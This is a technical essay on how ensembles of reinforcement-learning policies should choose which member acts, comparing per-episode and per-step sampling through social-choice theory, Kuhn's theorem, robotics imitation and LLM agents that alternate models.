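Chourasia and Singla attribute the pattern to proportional representation, and suggest it as another explanation of why bootstrapped DQN explores deeply. Randomness alone can't explain the pattern, because a committee rule based on summed ranks also picked its action at random and never scored above 0.13. Proportionality doesn't quite fit either. The first-choice rule does not guarantee it, as they acknowledge, and every action in a committee has the same chance of selection however many heads favour it. If nine heads favour one action and a tenth favours another, a committee of those two actions gives the tenth head's action a chance of one half, whereas the lottery would give it one tenth. Under all the successful rules, an action with little support still gets tried.

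The comparison with the committees is also slightly unfair to the lottery, because Chourasia and Singla tuned the committees' thresholds by hand and the lottery has no threshold to tune. They did not run a lottery that redraws at every step, so these scores don't measure the benefit of keeping one head for the whole episode.

### One election per episode

If actions are the candidates, a head's ballot on a single action implicitly assumes that the head will also win the later elections. L's Q-value of 1 for the first step left assumes that L will choose the next nine steps too. If R chooses them, the first step left is worth nothing to L.

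The difficulty goes away if the options are whole policies. In the ten-step corridor there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible walks. L ranks the walk that goes left every time first, R ranks the opposite walk first, and the system holds one election among all 1,024. The dictator chooses a walk once, and the system follows it for all ten steps. Treating walks as the options also meets the requirement in Gibbard's theorem that there be at least three. Each step of the corridor offers only two options, and with two options majority voting is strategyproof as well.

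Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, treat whole policies as options for a group of people with different reward functions. They represent each policy by its occupancy measure d, which records how often, on average, the policy visits each state and takes each action there. The policy's value to person i is

Σ d(s, a) × Rᵢ(s, a)

summed over all states and actions. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so nobody could write out a full ranking. To apply a rule that uses ranks, Alamdari and colleagues instead measure the volume of the set of occupancy measures that a person likes less than a given one. Random dictatorship needs no such device. It uses only the top of one ballot, and finding one good policy for one reward function is what a reinforcement-learning program does anyway.

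The same formula, however, restricts the rankings a voter can have. A policy that tosses a coin at the start between two others must have a value between theirs, so no voter can rank it above both. This violates Gibbard's condition that any ranking is possible, so his proof that the lottery is the only suitable rule no longer applies. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that when people's utilities are linear in a fixed set of features, random dictatorship is strategyproof and unanimous, but so are rules that hold a separate vote on each query the model will face. The queries are unconnected decisions, such as which patient should receive a kidney, so the result does not provide a good way to vote on each step of a corridor. The argument that voters gain nothing by lying under the lottery does not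 depend on which rankings are possible, so it holds for policies as it does for candidates.

Another reason to prefer whole policies is that rules that choose each component separately may not be strategyproof. *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Random Social Choice Functions over Product Domains* (Chatterji, Roy and Sen, 2012) analyses rules that split a decision into components and give each component its own dictator. Chatterji and Zeng prove that, if the set of possible preferences is rich enough, all such rules are strategyproof if and only if preferences are "top-separable". This means that, of two options that differ in only one component, a voter always prefers the one that matches their overall favourite in that component.

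Preferences over walks violate this condition. Suppose L's table also predicted a reward of 0.1 at the right exit, and the rule gave L the first step and R the other nine. L's favourite walk begins with a step left. But if R chooses the remaining steps, starting left leaves the agent in the interior, while starting right earns 0.1. L would therefore do better to report a favourite walk that starts right. Splitting the episode among several dictators can thus give members a reason to lie that they wouldn't have under a single dictator.

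### Where heads differ from voters

The heads L and R differ in belief. Both estimate the reward of the same environment, so with enough data from both exits they would agree, and at least one would turn out to have been wrong. Voters typically differ in interest, since two people who want to end up at different exits could agree on every fact about the corridor and still want different walks. Real disputes can involve both kinds of difference. Alamdari and colleagues similarly distinguish combining people's subjective preferences from treating votes as noisy estimates of a ground truth, and they note that a person's reward function may itself contain subjective beliefs.

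The lottery has the same probabilities whether it chooses among voters or heads, but the arguments for fairness do not carry over to heads. Amar defended proportional chances because all voters are entitled to equal influence. If the right exit turns out to be empty, nobody is wronged when the agent stops going there. The reason to give unpopular heads a chance is that their estimates may be correct, and using one episode to find out is often a small loss. This reason no longer applies once learning is over. If the members had instead learned from different people's reward functions, the arguments for fairness would apply fully, during both training and testing.

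The heads' reports are not strategic, either. Training moves a head's Q-values towards its targets, and nothing in the procedure rewards a head when the ensemble chooses the action it ranks highest. Bootstrapped DQN therefore doesn't need a strategyproof rule, and Gibbard's theorem gives its designers no reason to prefer the lottery to averaging or majority voting. Strategyproofness matters much more in the setting of Wojtowicz and colleagues, where people who supply preferences to a shared AI system could misrepresent them to shift its behaviour in their favour.

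A related benefit remains, because honest errors can look like exaggeration. Suppose nine heads value a step left at 1 and a step right at 0, while a tenth, badly wrong, values left at 0 and right at 100. Averaging gives 0.9 for left and 10 for right, so the faulty head determines the decision. Under the lottery, it controls one episode in ten on average.

Gibbard's voters also have fixed preferences and vote once. In an ensemble, all the heads learn from the data the drawn head collects, so each dictator influences the votes in later elections. The formula for P(x) holds for the next episode, given the current Q-values, but it does not fix any voter's share over a whole training run. The guarantee of honesty also covers only one election, so it does not rule out a strategic dictator avoiding the right exit to keep the other voters from learning what is there.

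The last difference concerns copies. Under random dictatorship, copying an option doesn't change the probabilities of the other options. If a near-duplicate of the left-hand walk is added, the two versions split the left side's probability and the right side keeps its own. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, call this property cloning-consistency. Duplicating the whole electorate has no effect either. But copying one voter does change the result. For example, adding a second L to the corridor raises the chance of going left from 1/2 to 2/3.

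Public elections limit this by giving each person one ballot, but a designer can add heads at will, and training can make heads alike. Lin and colleagues describe an ordinary single agent as an ensemble of identical members, and their pairs of active and passive agents as an ensemble in which all members but one are identical. Treating heads equally can therefore give more weight to a policy that several heads share.

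Whether this is a fault depends on why the heads agree. If they are fair samples from a posterior, a hypothesis that many heads share is probable and should guide many of the episodes. If they agree only because they share most of their layers, the extra episodes reflect the network's design rather than the evidence. A designer who knows that two heads are copies can give each half the usual weight. The rule is still a strategyproof random dictatorship, but it no longer treats every head alike.

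## What changes when the member is redrawn at every step?

Per-episode sampling runs a random dictatorship once, drawing one member to choose every action in the episode. Redrawing at every step repeats that draw before each action, with the same members and weights. In the ten-step corridor from the first section, this change alone keeps the agent from reaching either exit in almost every episode.

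### The corridor in numbers

Suppose each of the members L and R is drawn with probability one half. Under per-episode sampling, the agent always reaches an exit on the tenth step, left or right with equal probability. Under per-step redrawing, all 1,024 possible walks are equally likely, and only two of them reach an exit. The agent therefore succeeds in 2/1024, or about 0.2%, of episodes and needs 512 episodes on average to reach an exit. About 25% of episodes end in cell 0, where they began, and 89% end within four cells of it.

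Even when the weights strongly favour one member, the agent can miss both exits in most episodes. If the system draws R with probability 0.9 at each step, the agent takes ten steps right in about 35% of episodes (0.9¹⁰) and ten steps left almost never, so it misses both exits in about 65%.

If the episode has no time limit and lasts until the agent finds an exit, redrawing succeeds in the end, but it takes 100 steps on average. To see why, consider the agent's squared distance from the start. From cell x it moves to x + 1 or x − 1 with equal chances, so the average squared distance after the step is

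((x + 1)² + (x − 1)²) / 2 = x² + 1

When a fair coin picks the member at each step, the squared distance from the start grows by 1 per step on average. It is 100 at either exit, so reaching one takes about 100 steps on average. In general, an exit n cells away takes n steps under one member and about n² under redrawing. Each exit still receives half the episodes, so without discounting the delay doesn't reduce the expected return. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 at the exit is worth 0.90 under per-episode sampling and about 0.46 on average under redrawing.

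With the ten-step limit back in place, redrawing at every step is worse for both members by their own estimates. Before any draw, by L's table, per-episode sampling is worth 1/2, the chance of ending at the left exit, and per-step redrawing is worth 1/1024, which is 512 times less. R's table gives the same two values.

L's Q-value of 1 for going left on the first step is correct only if L also chooses the next nine steps. If a coin flip decides each of those steps, going left first is worth 1/512 to L. Thompson DQN, which redraws at every step, failed for the same reason on the long chains that Osband and colleagues tested.

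### Weights that follow the history

A theorem that Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 shows that it is sometimes fine for a system to randomise in the middle of an episode.

A player can randomise in two ways in a game with several moves. A mixed strategy is a lottery over complete plans, held before the game begins. A behaviour strategy is a separate lottery over actions at each decision. A player has perfect recall if, at every move, they remember everything they knew and did at their earlier moves. Kuhn's theorem, as Foo and Schipper (2025) state it in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, is that a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy, meaning one that reaches every point in the game with the same probability.

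Per-episode sampling is a mixed strategy in a one-player game, with the members as the complete plans. If the system keeps a record of its past actions, some step-by-step lottery must therefore reproduce per-episode sampling exactly, and we can work out which one.

Let wᵢ be member i's prior weight, its chance of being drawn at the start. Suppose the agent has taken t steps, and write πᵢ(aₖ) for the probability that member i gave to the k-th action in the state where the agent took it. The probability that the system drew member i and that this history followed is

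wᵢ × πᵢ(a₁) × … × πᵢ(aₜ) × E

where E is the probability that the environment responded as it did. E is the same for every member, because the environment responds to the action regardless of which member chose it. Dividing by the total over all members cancels E and gives the probability that member i is in charge:

Wᵢ = wᵢ πᵢ(a₁) … πᵢ(aₜ) / Σⱼ wⱼ πⱼ(a₁) … πⱼ(aₜ)

A member's current weight is its prior weight times the probability it gave to each past action, rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1. At every step, the system can draw a member with these weights, take that member's action, discard the draw and update the weights. The probability of each action is then a fraction whose denominator equals the previous step's numerator. Multiplying these fractions over a whole episode cancels those terms and leaves the sum, over the members, of the prior weight times the probability that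 the member would have produced the whole episode, which is the same probability that per-episode sampling gives.

In the corridor, both members start with weight 1/2. L never steps right, so one step right takes L's weight to 0 and R's to 1. The system still draws a member before each of the remaining nine steps, but it can only draw R, so every episode that begins with a step right ends at the right exit.

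The weights move more gradually if the members are random. Suppose L steps left 90% of the time and R steps right 90% of the time. After one step right, R's weight is 0.9, and the chance that the next step also goes right is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it does, R's weight rises to about 0.99. If the next step goes left instead, R's weight returns to 1/2, since both members are equally likely to step right and then left.

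The heads in bootstrapped DQN are deterministic, apart from any added noise, so each action the agent takes either reduces a head's weight to zero or leaves it among the heads that share the weight. If seven of ten heads rank the agent's first action highest, each of those seven then has weight 1/7. The group shrinks again the next time the seven differ on which action ranks highest. As long as they all rank the same action highest, it makes no difference which of them the system draws.

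Per-step redrawing therefore fails because its weights stay fixed whatever the agent has done, not because it randomises at every step. A system can keep the lottery's behaviour by storing either the name of the drawn member or a weight for each member, updated as the agent acts. Per-step redrawing stores neither. Kuhn also proved that some memory is needed in general, because in any game without perfect recall, at least one mixed strategy has no equivalent behaviour strategy. Foo and Schipper note that most textbooks omit this half of the theorem.

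The translation also works in the other direction. Sakos (2025), in the lecture notes *Foundations of Extensive Form Games*, proves that a player with perfect recall can replace any behaviour strategy with a lottery over complete plans, by making the random choice for every possible decision in advance. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) uses the same construction in reinforcement learning to turn a random policy into a draw among deterministic ones at the start of each episode. Redrawing the member at every step in the corridor is therefore equivalent to drawing one of the 1,024 walks at the start and following it to the end. Neither L nor R would make 1,022 of those walks, so committing to a walk at the start does not ensure that the episode follows one member's policy.

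A program can also learn the right weights without calculating them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) describes a poker program that trains one network to imitate the average of its past strategies. Fixed weights would give the wrong average, because some of those strategies would seldom have reached the current situation. The program plays each hand under a single policy, records the actions from its current best strategy, and trains the network to predict them from the cards and the betting so far. The betting record includes the player's own past actions, so the network can learn how much each old strategy should count at that point in the hand.

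### Memory instead of commitment in robots

Robots that learn by imitation have the same difficulty, because people often demonstrate a task in several ways. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) describes a case with two valid paths to the same goal. If the robot draws each action independently, consecutive actions can come from different paths, which makes the motion jittery. In one test in *WarmPrior* (2026), half the demonstrations pass above each obstacle and half below. A policy that chooses again each time it plans can swing rapidly between the two.

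A common remedy for oscillation is to execute several planned actions before observing again. According to *WarmPrior*, the oscillation then persists wherever one run of actions meets the next. The paper's method biases the random starting point of each new plan so that consecutive plans tend to agree. The robot can still replan at every step, but it keeps to one route within an attempt and may take the other on the next. This resembles per-episode sampling, although the system never explicitly selects a member.

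*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether memory can replace committing to a run of actions. Imitation policies usually receive only the latest one or two camera frames, whereas the people they imitate remember what they were doing. The paper trained policies on demonstrations from automated experts, only some of which used memory to choose their actions. Policies that received two frames generally did best choosing a new action at every step if the expert had no memory, but benefited from longer uninterrupted runs of actions if it did. This benefit disappeared once the policies received a long enough history, and choosing at every step then worked best.

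This pattern fits Kuhn's theorem, with the expert's hidden memory in place of the drawn member, but only loosely, since these policies learned from data and did not calculate any weights. Another explanation with some support is that an uninterrupted run gives small errors fewer chances to build up. An earlier study of a tool-hanging task found that long runs helped even when the expert had no memory. Zeng and colleagues suspect that this result came from a small training set, or from an expert that failed about 30% of the time and whose failures the researchers had filtered out. In their own experiments, reducing the build-up of errors had some effect, but changing the expert's use of memory had a much larger one.

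### Which member is in charge and which is correct

After one step right in the corridor, R's weight is 1. This weight is the probability that the system drew R, so R's prediction about the reward at the right exit may still be wrong.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analyse what happens when a system confuses the two. Their example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, and a model learns from watching. If the expert opens box 1, the model can safely infer that the prize is in box 1. The model then has to choose for itself without knowing where the prize is, and it picks box 1 at random. If it treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it becomes certain that it will find the prize, whichever box it picked, even though the correct probability is still one half.

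Ortega and colleagues argue that the expert's choice was evidence of the prize's location because the location caused it. The location did not cause the model's choice, so treating that choice as evidence was a mistake. Ortega and colleagues therefore treat a system's own actions as interventions, a term from causal theory for setting a variable from outside instead of observing it. A system can learn from the results of an intervention, but the intervention itself is no evidence about what came before it.

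The corridor needs both kinds of inference, and they use different factors. The draw did cause the agent's steps, so the steps are good evidence of which member is in charge. The location of the reward did not cause them. If member i stands for a hypothesis about where the rewards are, the probability that this hypothesis is correct is proportional to

wᵢ × Pᵢ(o₁) × … × Pᵢ(oₜ)

where Pᵢ(oₖ) is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the k-th observation, given the action that the agent took. The probabilities of the actions themselves do not appear.

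Suppose exactly one of the two exits gives a reward, each is equally likely to be the one, and the system has drawn R. For nine steps, the agent passes through cells where both members predict no reward. R is certainly in charge, but the probability that its prediction is correct stays at 1/2. On the tenth step, the agent reaches the right exit and gets no reward. The probability that R is correct falls to 0, but the probability that R was in charge remains 1. A program that multiplied all the factors together would give both members a probability of 0, because L would never have gone right and R predicted a reward there.

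Correct beliefs do not by themselves make a system keep to one hypothesis, however. The rule that Ortega and colleagues derive is a form of Thompson sampling. Before each action, the system samples a hypothesis from beliefs updated on its observations but not on its own actions, then acts as an expert would under that hypothesis. In the corridor, no observation before the exits can change those beliefs, so each step is a fair coin toss. The first informative visit to an exit would take 512 episodes on average, whereas per-episode sampling makes one in the first episode. If we treat the whole walk as a single action, the same rule draws one hypothesis per episode and the delay disappears.

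In Bootstrapped DQN, the draw decides only which head acts. The heads' Q-values change only through training, so being drawn does not in itself make a head more credible.

### Matching the averages without a memory

A policy with no memory at all can still reproduce a good deal of what the lottery does. In a Markov decision process, where the current state contains everything that matters for what happens next, some memoryless policy has the same occupancy measure as the lottery. It therefore visits each state and takes each action there equally often on average. The policy takes action a in state s with probability

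p(a | s) = d(s, a) / d(s)

where d(s, a) is how often the lottery takes action a in state s, and d(s) is how often it visits s. Alamdari and colleagues use the same ratio to turn an occupancy measure back into a policy.

Under per-episode sampling, as Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) point out in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, the lottery's state visits are the weighted average of the members' visits. The ratio therefore becomes

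p(a | s) = Σ wᵢ dᵢ(s) πᵢ(a | s) / Σ wᵢ dᵢ(s)

A member's weight in a state is its prior weight times how often it visits that state. This weight combines all the paths that lead to the state, whereas Kuhn's weights depend on the particular path the agent took.

The proof is short if, as in the corridor, the state includes the number of steps left. Both procedures start in the same state. Suppose that at some step they have the same chance of being in each state. Because of the ratio, the memoryless policy then takes each action there as often as the lottery does. The environment's transition probabilities are the same for both, so the procedures also match at the next step, and at every step after that. Their occupancy measures are therefore equal, and so are their expected returns, which depend only on the occupancy measure and the rewards.

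In *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022), Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman prove a version that also covers infinite state sets and undiscounted tasks, under a mild condition on the number of visits. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) cites several formal proofs of the simpler discounted case, the earliest from 1996, although Laroche and his coauthors believed there were none.

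In the corridor, the memoryless policy reproduces whole episodes as well as the averages. Only R visits the cells to the right of the start, so R has all the weight there, and L has all the weight to the left. The agent tosses a coin in cell 0 and then keeps walking in the same direction. It needs no memory because its position shows which member to follow. Per-step redrawing is memoryless too, but it gives L and R the same weights in every cell, including cells that one of them would never enter. Hazan and colleagues construct a six-state example of the same error, in which averaging two policies' action probabilities equally in every state spreads the visits less evenly than the two policies do on average.

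### Two routes that cross

When two members pass through the same state on their way to different places, the current state can't replace a memory of which member was drawn. For example, suppose a courier starts each day at a depot and crosses the main square. Member A takes the north street to the square, then goes to the harbour. Member B takes the south street to the square, then goes to the station. The courier follows each member on half the days, and earns 3 for the north street, 0 for the south street, 1 for the harbour and 5 for the station.

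Under the lottery, all journeys pass through the square, and half of them go from there to the harbour, so the memoryless policy chooses the harbour with probability 1/2 when it is in the square. It also makes a 50/50 choice at the depot. Because the two choices are independent, the policy produces four different journeys instead of two.

| Journey | Reward | Per-episode lottery | Memoryless policy |
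|---|---|---|---|
| North street, harbour | 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| North street, station | 8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| South street, harbour | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| South street, station | 5 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Both procedures use each street and reach each destination on half the days, and both earn 4.5 on average. But half of the memoryless policy's journeys join the start of one member's route to the end of the other's.

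Kuhn's weights would prevent this. In the square, a courier who remembered taking the north street would give all the weight to A and go to the harbour. Someone who watched whole journeys could tell the two procedures apart, though daily counts for each street and destination would not be enough.

The mixed journeys do not change the courier's average earnings over many days. They also make little difference to a learning program that treats each step separately, as bootstrapped DQN does when it trains on single steps from its memory. Laroche and colleagues use this fact to extend proofs about data from one memoryless policy to data from many policies. They warn that it does not apply to programs that learn from whole trajectories, such as Decision Transformers, which learn which actions tend to occur in runs with high returns.

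The mixed journeys matter to anyone who cares about the result of a single day. Under the lottery, the courier always earns 4 or 5. Under the memoryless policy, the courier earns only 1 on a quarter of days, and the standard deviation of earnings rises from 0.5 to 2.5. The two procedures are therefore very different when judged after the draw, even though their expected returns are identical.

They matter even more if success depends on whether the second half of the journey matches the first. Suppose the courier collects a parcel for the harbour on the north street or a parcel for the station on the south street, and earns a reward only for delivering it to the right place. The lottery succeeds every day, while the policy that tosses a coin in the square succeeds on half of the days. The theorem still holds, because the square alone no longer fully describes the state. Once the state includes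 the parcel, the two routes no longer share a state, and a memoryless policy can deliver every parcel correctly.

A designer cannot always tell in advance what the state leaves out. In *Frequency-Aware Flow Matching for Continuous and Consistent Robotic Action Generation*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) test robot policies on demonstrations that follow two mirror-image wave-shaped paths. Where the paths cross, the robot's position does not show which one it has been following. Of the methods they compared, only their own reproduced both paths correctly. *Conditional Trajectory Peaks* (2026) describes a similar failure when a robot switches between incompatible routes as it replans. Each piece of the movement is feasible, but the attempt as a whole can still fail.

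Mixing routes can also help. In the version without parcels, the best journey is along the north street and then to the station, which earns 8. The courier never makes this journey under the lottery.

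## How long should one member stay in charge?

Bootstrapped DQN redraws its head when the game resets, and Thompson DQN redraws at every step. A designer can also keep one member in charge for any other number of steps, up to the whole life of the system.

If each member's term is short, the agent may switch members before it finishes a plan. Suppose that in the ten-step corridor the system redraws the member in charge with probability p before each step after the first. Half of the redraws pick the member already in charge, so the agent reaches an exit with probability (1 − p/2)⁹. This is 0.2% for p = 1, 63% for p = 0.1 and 96% for p = 0.01.

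A long term delays the use of new evidence. In posterior sampling, the policy in charge reflects what the learner believed when it drew that policy, and anything it learns later has no effect until the next draw. If p = 0.01 and the environment never resets, an agent that finds its exit empty will follow the same mistaken policy for about 100 more steps.

### Tasks that never reset

A program that runs a warehouse day and night has no resets to mark the end of a term, so it needs some other rule for when to redraw. Ouyang, Nayyar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes*, let the agent's experience decide. Their learner runs the same loop as PSRL, but draws a new environment as soon as either of these things happens:

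- The term has lasted one step longer than the term before it.
- The agent has taken some action in some state more than twice as often as it had when the term began.

Under the first rule alone, terms would last two steps, then three, then four, and a million steps would contain about 1,400 terms. The second rule ends a term early when new data accumulate quickly. An untried action has a count of zero, so taking it once ends the term. The learner therefore redraws at every step when it first moves through unfamiliar states, which seems poorly suited to deep exploration. It can carry out long plans without interruption only where it already has plenty of experience.

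The guarantee holds all the same, and its proof puts a price on both sides of the trade-off. Let H be the span, the largest difference that the starting state can make to the total cost under the optimal policy. A policy may accept costs now to reach a better position, and a change of policy can waste that investment, which is worth at most H. With S states and A actions, the expected regret after T steps is at most

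(H + 1) √(2SAT log T) + 49HS √(AT log(AT))

The first part is H + 1 times an upper limit on the number of draws, so it is roughly the loss from interruptions. The second part is the loss from acting on mistaken beliefs. The count rule limits this loss because, for any state and action, one term can add only about as much data as the learner already had. Both parts grow more slowly than T, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

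The first rule also repairs a gap in the PSRL proof, which treats the drawn environment and the real one as interchangeable on average. That argument does not apply directly here because the length of a term depends on which environment the learner drew. Under the rule, however, a term can be at most one step longer than the previous one, so the learner knows a limit on its length before drawing.

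Ouyang and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, known costs, and a prior that covers only environments with a span of at most H. The environment must also be "weakly communicating", meaning the agent can get from any state to any other, except any states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. The learner does not need to know H or T in advance. *Bayesian Learning of Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adapts the algorithm to countably infinite sets of states.

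Counting visits doesn't work when the state is a screen image, because the agent may never see the same screen twice. *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (Xu, Dong and Van Roy, 2022) therefore ends terms at random. At every step, the learner draws a new policy with probability p and otherwise keeps its current one, so a term lasts 1/p steps on average. Bootstrapped DQN could use the same rule by drawing a new head with probability p at each step.

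The value of p also determines how far ahead the learner should plan. A policy drawn now will still be in charge h steps later with probability (1 − p)ʰ. Its expected total reward over the term therefore equals its expected return with a discount factor of γ = 1 − p, and the learner chooses the policy that maximises this return. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to an average term of 100 steps.

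For a run of T steps, Xu and colleagues set p = √(SA/T) and prove that expected regret is at most of order τS√(AT), ignoring logarithmic factors, where τ limits how far the optimal policy's total reward can drift from the total expected from its long-run average. With 100 states, 4 actions and a million steps, p is 0.02, so the average term is 50 steps and the learner draws about 20,000 times. If the run is four times as long, the average term doubles to 100 steps. If p stays fixed for all run lengths, the loss per step does not shrink to zero, but lowering p over time can avoid this.

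The coin flip doesn't depend on what the agent is doing, so it will sometimes end a term one step before a plan succeeds. Yet this bound has the same order as Ouyang and colleagues' bound, under similar assumptions about the environment, and both rules draw a member on the order of √(SAT) times, again ignoring logarithms. Over long runs, the number of draws may matter more than their timing, though both bounds are upper limits and the actual losses could differ.

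*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) assumes much less about the environment and proves less. The next observation may depend on the entire history, the agent may see only part of the environment, and some mistakes may be permanent. The main requirement is that the true environment belongs to a countable list and has positive prior probability.

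Their learner redraws once per effective horizon, the number of steps that contains all but a small fraction ε of the total discount weight. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 5%, that is 299 steps. This follows Strens's suggestion that a term should last about as long as the agent needs to plan ahead. Because ε shrinks during the run, terms get longer when the discount factor is constant.

Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the learner's discounted value and the best achievable one tends to zero, but they give no rate. To show that regret grows more slowly than time, they have to assume "recoverability", which means that an agent that has acted badly so far can still regain almost everything by switching to the optimal policy, with the remaining loss shrinking to zero over time. They also advise taking the first result "with a grain of salt", because an agent caught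 in a trap has no good actions left, so whatever it does there counts as optimal.

### When a shorter term is better

Drawing a new member at every decision is harmless in a bandit. Even in tasks with many steps, keeping one member in charge for a long time can do harm if the agent has reason to turn back midway.

In an example from Leike and colleagues, an agent can get a reward of 1/2 per step by staying where it is, or take two unrewarded steps along a side path that may have opened. In the real environment the path never opens, but the agent can never rule out that it will open later, so it never stops drawing the hypothesis that the path is open. After the first step along the path, the best move is to go back, but the drawn policy always takes the second step. This loses the agent at least (γ − γ²)/2 in value, which is 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1 if γ is 0.9.

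These trips become rarer, so the average performance still converges, but they never stop on any single run. Leike and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that redrawing at every step could solve the problem under strong assumptions about discounting. They also mention a 2010 proof by Ortega and Braun that, with redrawing at every step, the learner's action probabilities converge to those of the optimal policy. The proof holds only for a finite set of environments and under two demanding technical conditions.

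### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a case where redrawing at every decision beats any lottery held at the start. A driver leaving a bar has to take the second highway exit to get home. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. The second has a payoff of 4, and driving past both leads to a motel, with a payoff of 1. The two exits look the same, and the driver cannot remember whether he has already passed one.

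A fixed plan has to prescribe the same action at both junctions, so only two are available. "Always exit" pays 0 and "always continue" pays 1. If the driver draws one of these plans at the bar, with probability q for "always exit", the expected payoff is

q × 0 + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q

which is never more than 1.

Now suppose the driver draws again at each junction and exits with probability p. The driver gets home by continuing once and then exiting, and reaches the motel by continuing twice. The expected payoff is

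4(1 − p)p + (1 − p)² = 1 + 2p − 3p²

A fair coin gives 1.25, while the best value of p, 1/3, gives 4/3. With that value, the driver leaves at the first exit with probability 3/9, gets home with probability 2/9 and reaches the motel with probability 4/9.

If we treat the two plans as members, per-step redrawing wins because the only good journey combines one member's first action with the other's second. The courier in the previous section also did best by joining two members' routes, but there a designer could add the combined route as a third member. A designer can't do the same for the driver, because "continue, then exit" requires knowing which junction is which. A driver who counted the junctions passed could follow that plan and earn 4 every time.

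Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomising along the way can help only when the decision-maker forgets in this way. If a decision-maker never passes through two indistinguishable situations in the same run, then for every step-by-step lottery some fixed plan does at least as well. They credit the result to Isbell (1957). This kind of forgetting can easily arise in reinforcement learning. A deterministic policy that sees only the last few frames of a game faces the driver's problem whenever two moments in one episode look identical but call for different actions.

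The example is better known for a puzzle about when the driver should decide. At the bar, the best plan is to exit with probability 1/3. Piccione and Rubinstein argue that a driver who follows this plan and reaches a junction should believe with probability 0.6 that it is the first. Given that belief, the driver would maximise expected payoff by exiting with probability 2/3 instead, despite having learned nothing unexpected. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the two stages differ but are not inconsistent. The comparison with the lottery over fixed plans concerns only the payoffs expected at the bar, so it does not depend on who is right.

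### Language models that take turns

In August 2025, SWE-bench (2025), the team behind a benchmark of real software repairs, tried the shortest possible term, one command, with two language models. Their program, mini-SWE-agent, fixes a bug by issuing one shell command at a time. Before each command, it picked GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 at random and sent that model the same prompt and the whole history so far.

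On a random sample of 50 tasks, the pair solved 39, compared with 33 for Sonnet 4 alone and 32 for GPT-5 alone. The six-task lead over Sonnet 4 could be chance. But on the full set of 500 tasks, the random mixture also outscored both models, as did a version that strictly alternated between them, which solved 333.

SWE-bench did not test drawing one model per task, but the expected score for doing so is the average of the two models' separate scores. On the 50 tasks that average is 32.5, which is lower than the score from redrawing the model at every step. In the corridor, redrawing at every step did worse than drawing once per episode.

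The other combinations did not repeat the success. GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 31 tasks, about the same as the 30.5 that a per-task lottery would average. GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano solved 20, fewer than the 24 that a per-task lottery would average. SWE-bench notes that GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 were the only two models with similar performance.

XBOW, a security company that alternates models in the same way, suggests why mixing might help. Suppose a task needs five good ideas, and one model can easily produce three of them and the other model the remaining two. Neither model is likely to finish the task alone, but a mixture might.

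In an earlier experiment with chatbots for casual conversation, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024, *Blending Is All You Need*) drew one of three small models at random, with equal chances, for every reply. The models had 6 to 13 billion parameters. The researchers assigned separate groups of users on a chat platform to this blend, to each of its three members, and to the much larger GPT-3.5, and followed them for 30 days. The paper gives the group size as 5,000 in one place and at least 10,000 in another.

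On day 20, the blend beat all three members and GPT-3.5 on engagement (roughly, time spent chatting) and retention (the share of users who came back). It used about a twentieth of GPT-3.5's computation. Engagement and retention measure whether people kept talking, which is a much weaker test of planning than repairing software. No group got a new chatbot for each conversation, so the variety of chatbots may have mattered more than switching between replies.

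### How a shared history carries a plan

In the corridor, L steps left whatever R has just done, but before acting, a language model reads what its predecessor wrote. The mini-SWE-agent prompt (SWE-bench, 2025) tells the model to write a "THOUGHT" with its reasoning and plan before each command, and the program adds all of this to the history. The draw still has fixed weights, but the chosen model's action depends on the history, so it can continue a plan that its predecessor made.

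SWE-bench did not test this explanation by hiding the thoughts, but other experiments show that an inherited history influences models a good deal. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had one model handle a conversation up to the last turn and another finish it, for every pairing of nine models. On a test of following instructions that accumulate over three turns, GPT-5-nano succeeded about 13 percentage points more often after Claude Sonnet 4.5 than after its own earlier turns, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did nearly 8 points worse after GPT-5-nano than after its own. About a quarter of the switches had a statistically significant effect. On questions about a written passage, models sometimes stayed consistent with earlier answers instead of rechecking the passage, which was still in their context.

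Habits also carry over from one model to the next. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave models sequences of linked tasks, such as purchases that had to fit together, and changed the model once between tasks. A small model that normally typed short product searches wrote more detailed ones after inheriting a larger model's history, and in one case bought the right item where it would otherwise have bought the wrong one. Across three kinds of task, the small model completed 28.6% of the remaining work with the larger model's full history, but only 12.5% with the written reasoning removed. The reasoning may have helped by passing on useful facts, by showing how to approach the work, or both.

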